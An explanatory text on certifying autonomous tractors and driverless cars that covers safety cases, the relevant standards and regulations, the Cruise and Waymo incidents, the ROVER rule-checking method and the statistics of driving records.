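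The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of requirements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these will apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly. The Commission must add rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A machine certified in 2026 has therefore been assessed against incomplete AI requirements.

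Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, list quality management, risk management and technical documentation as mandatory for assessment by a notified body. None of these requirements makes a formal proof compulsory. A manufacturer could include a proof in the documentation, but would still have to explain what it contributes to the machine's safety.

### How a safety case works

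A safety case explains why a machine is considered safe by dividing a main claim, such as "this tractor is acceptably safe in this yard", into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. It also records the assumptions behind each step.

Suppose a developer claims that a tractor driving at up to 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) will stop before hitting a person standing in its lane. The developer assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s² with a loaded trailer. The tractor then covers 3 m while reacting and 9 m while braking. Its sensors are supposed to detect people at 15 m, which leaves 3 m to spare.

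| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tractor stops within 12 m if the assumptions hold | Formal proof | An error in the model |
| It reacts within 0.5 s | Timing analysis and tests on its computer | A slower reaction in the logs |
| It brakes at 2 m/s² or more | Brake tests and service logs | Weaker braking with a heavy trailer |
| It detects a person at 15 m | Trials and field data | A late or missed detection |

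The proof supports only the first claim, and the main claim fails if any of the others is false. If the logs showed that the heaviest trailers reduce braking in the rain to 1.2 m/s², the tractor would need 18 m to stop from 6 m/s. The developer would then have to lower its speed in those conditions to 5.4 m/s or enable it to detect people further ahead.

The perception claim is probably the weakest of the four. If the tractor detects a person in 3,000 independent trials without a miss, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a tractor that meets someone in its lane ten times a day could miss one person every 100 days. To support a lower miss rate, the developer would need far more trials, or a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

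Wolny and colleagues see a consensus among safety researchers in favour of safety cases for AI but acknowledge that experimental evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Machinery makers rarely write them, and the main machinery standards do not require them. Researchers also disagree about how to structure the argument. One problem is that a case may include the claims that the training data are sufficient and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. Nobody can judge these claims separately, because how good the data must be depends on how good the model must be.

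Oxa has experience of this approach. *Oxbotica achieves safety landmark with autonomous vehicle assessment*, published under the company's former name, describes how BSI assessed Oxa's safety case for road trials against British specifications. That assessment covered trials and testing, so it does not show what argument TÜV SÜD received for the tractor.

### Where the standards leave room for a proof

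Three standards written mainly for road vehicles show where formal evidence could go, and Wolny and colleagues think machinery could borrow from them.

UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address, and helps an assessor judge whether the case is reasonably complete. It does not prescribe a verification method. A proof can support one claim in the case if the case also justifies the proof's assumptions. Under UL 4600, developers should also track measurements that show whether their claims remain true in service. For the tractor, one such measurement would be the lowest braking rate recorded each week.

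ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to detect a person in dark clothing at dusk. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number that remain unknown. Formal tools help when the conditions can be modelled. A counterexample identifies a previously unknown hazard, and a proof rules out further failures within the modelled range. Neither can reveal a condition missing from the model, as with the skid marks on TaxiNet's runway.

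ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI components themselves. It describes safety-related properties that developers can use to build an argument about a trained model, and that argument becomes part of the wider safety case. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to an object detector in a car and includes a step for verifying the AI component. In that step, a stability proof could show that small changes in brightness never make the detector lose a particular pedestrian, but the claim that it finds pedestrians in general would still depend on test data.

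Wolny and colleagues warn that following all this guidance can hardly guarantee an argument strong enough for a notified body to accept. They suggest looking for the weak steps in a safety case and collecting field data about the assumptions behind those steps.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

For road vehicles, the safety case is becoming part of international law. UN Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping, but the rules that the UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 cover automated driving systems in general. Under these rules, a system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

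The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of documented procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, and must present a safety case. Authorities or their technical services audit both and test the claims on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must monitor the vehicle after it goes on sale and report safety-relevant events. Formal proofs are accepted as evidence in the safety case but are not required.

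Two legal texts are needed because countries approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises approvals from other members. In countries such as the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so these countries use the Global Technical Regulation, which each must write into national law. The new UN Regulation should take effect in January 2027 if it follows the timetable of Regulation No. 157, which the forum also adopted in June and which took effect the following January.

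The EU acted before the UN. Its approval law has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market since 2022, according to an EU implementing regulation of 2026.

### Cruise and the limits of a collision proof

Two cases in the United States show how events on the road can narrow a vehicle's operating limits after approval. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to roughly 12 km/h.

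On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The DMV judged the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. In November the company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

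Proofs of the usual collision property assume that a pedestrian cannot suddenly appear closer to the car than its stopping distance. In this event the pedestrian landed within that distance, so such a proof would not have covered the collision or anything the car did next. Under Mobileye's RSS rules, the human driver might well have been to blame for the first impact, but the dragging was a separate act by the Cruise car.

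Many of the designs in earlier sections depend on a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, which for a car is often a stop at the side of the road. Here the manoeuvre that was supposed to reduce the risk caused further injury. A developer could instead prove that the car never moves after contact until someone has checked around it. The control logic for this is simple, but the proof would assume that the car notices every contact. If the rule also allowed the car to pull over after a side impact, the proof would depend on the car classifying the impact correctly, which it failed to do in this case. Applying the rule to every contact avoids this problem, but the car would then block traffic after minor scrapes.

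### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025. Some of the cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, sometimes after slowing or stopping first. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 such incidents during the autumn, including several after Waymo updated the software.

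The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo declined and relied instead on a software recall meant to stop the cars from passing stopped buses. Either measure would narrow the operating envelope, the first by restricting when the cars could drive and the second by removing one action.

No child was hit in these incidents, so all of them satisfied the collision property. A developer would have needed to state the traffic rule separately, for example as "while a bus ahead has its stop arm out, the car does not pass it". Trying to prove that property could have exposed a planner that stops and then sets off too early. Any proof would still depend on the perception system recognising the bus and its stop arm, even when another vehicle partly blocks the view.

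### Checking recorded behaviour with ROVER

Regulators usually can't inspect a company's planner or neural networks, so it is hard for them to prove that its robots follow a rule. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only recordings of what the robot did. The regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. The rules can describe how long a condition lasts, what must follow an event and the order of events.

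Software then gives each run a score for each rule. If the rule is "never exceed 6 m/s", a run that peaks at 5.5 m/s scores +0.5 and one that peaks at 6.8 m/s scores −0.8. ROVER reports the sum of all scores, the worst score, and the average score among runs that broke the rule. The sum alone can hide a violation. If 99 runs score +0.5 and one scores −0.8, the total is still +48.7. When the worst score is far below the average for runs that broke the rule, the regulator asks the developer to look for rare but severe failures.

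Sakano and colleagues tested the method on a driving program for the video game *Mario Kart* and on a small mobile robot. They used the scores to change the programs' training rewards, then retrained them. Across six rules, the share of runs that satisfied a rule rose by an average of 43.8 per cent. The total score improved for every rule, but the severity of violations fell for only three. On a real TurtleBot3 robot, compliance with a rule about smooth movement improved by 27 per cent.

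ROVER would suit the school-bus rule well, because a regulator could apply it to every recorded encounter with a stopped bus. It could also express the rule that a car must stay still after a crash. But a recording can show a violation of that rule only if it contains a crash, and Cruise's recordings may have contained nothing like the San Francisco crash. Sakano and colleagues call their method verification, but it checks only a sample of runs, and they state that it does not address coverage or the search for rare events.

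### Driving records as grounds for expansion

Companies that want to operate in more places or at higher speeds often point to their driving records. Waymo has published a comparison covering 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. It reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 80 per cent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The reduction is too large to dismiss as chance. A driving record also includes the effects of perception errors, worn parts and other people's bad driving, which a proof has to make assumptions about or leave out.

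Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car over those 127 million miles, the record would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the national average. Showing that the rate was no higher than average would take about 250 million miles without a death, all on comparable roads and without important software changes.

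Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart the count after every change to the planning software. That is too strict for small updates, but the concern is reasonable. Retraining made TaxiNet worse in one experiment, and Waymo's cars kept passing buses after an update meant to prevent this. The bus incidents overlapped with the end of the period in which Waymo reported its large safety gains, and a count of crashes does not include dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone.

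Regulators ask for far less test driving than it would take to show statistically that a car is as safe as a human driver. Rules that California's DMV proposed in 2025 would make developers of light vehicles complete at least 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage of permits. If a car completes that distance without a serious failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. The requirement can still screen out a poor system.

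Records of safe driving are weakest as evidence about conditions the vehicle has not yet met. Suppose the operator of the tractor in the safety-case example wants to raise its speed from 6 to 6.8 m/s. Years of safe driving at the old speed do not show that it can stop in time at the new one. The proof shows that the stopping distance grows from 12 m to just under 15 m, which uses up the whole detection range. The operator then knows to test, before approving the change, whether the sensors detect people at 15 m and whether the brakes deliver 2 m/s² at the higher speed.

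If the operator instead wants to use the tractor in a yard with cyclists, the old proof helps much less, because it covers only people standing still. The developer would need a new model that includes cyclists' speed, and new trials of how reliably the sensors detect them. A cautious operator would run the tractor slowly or under supervision until those trials were complete.
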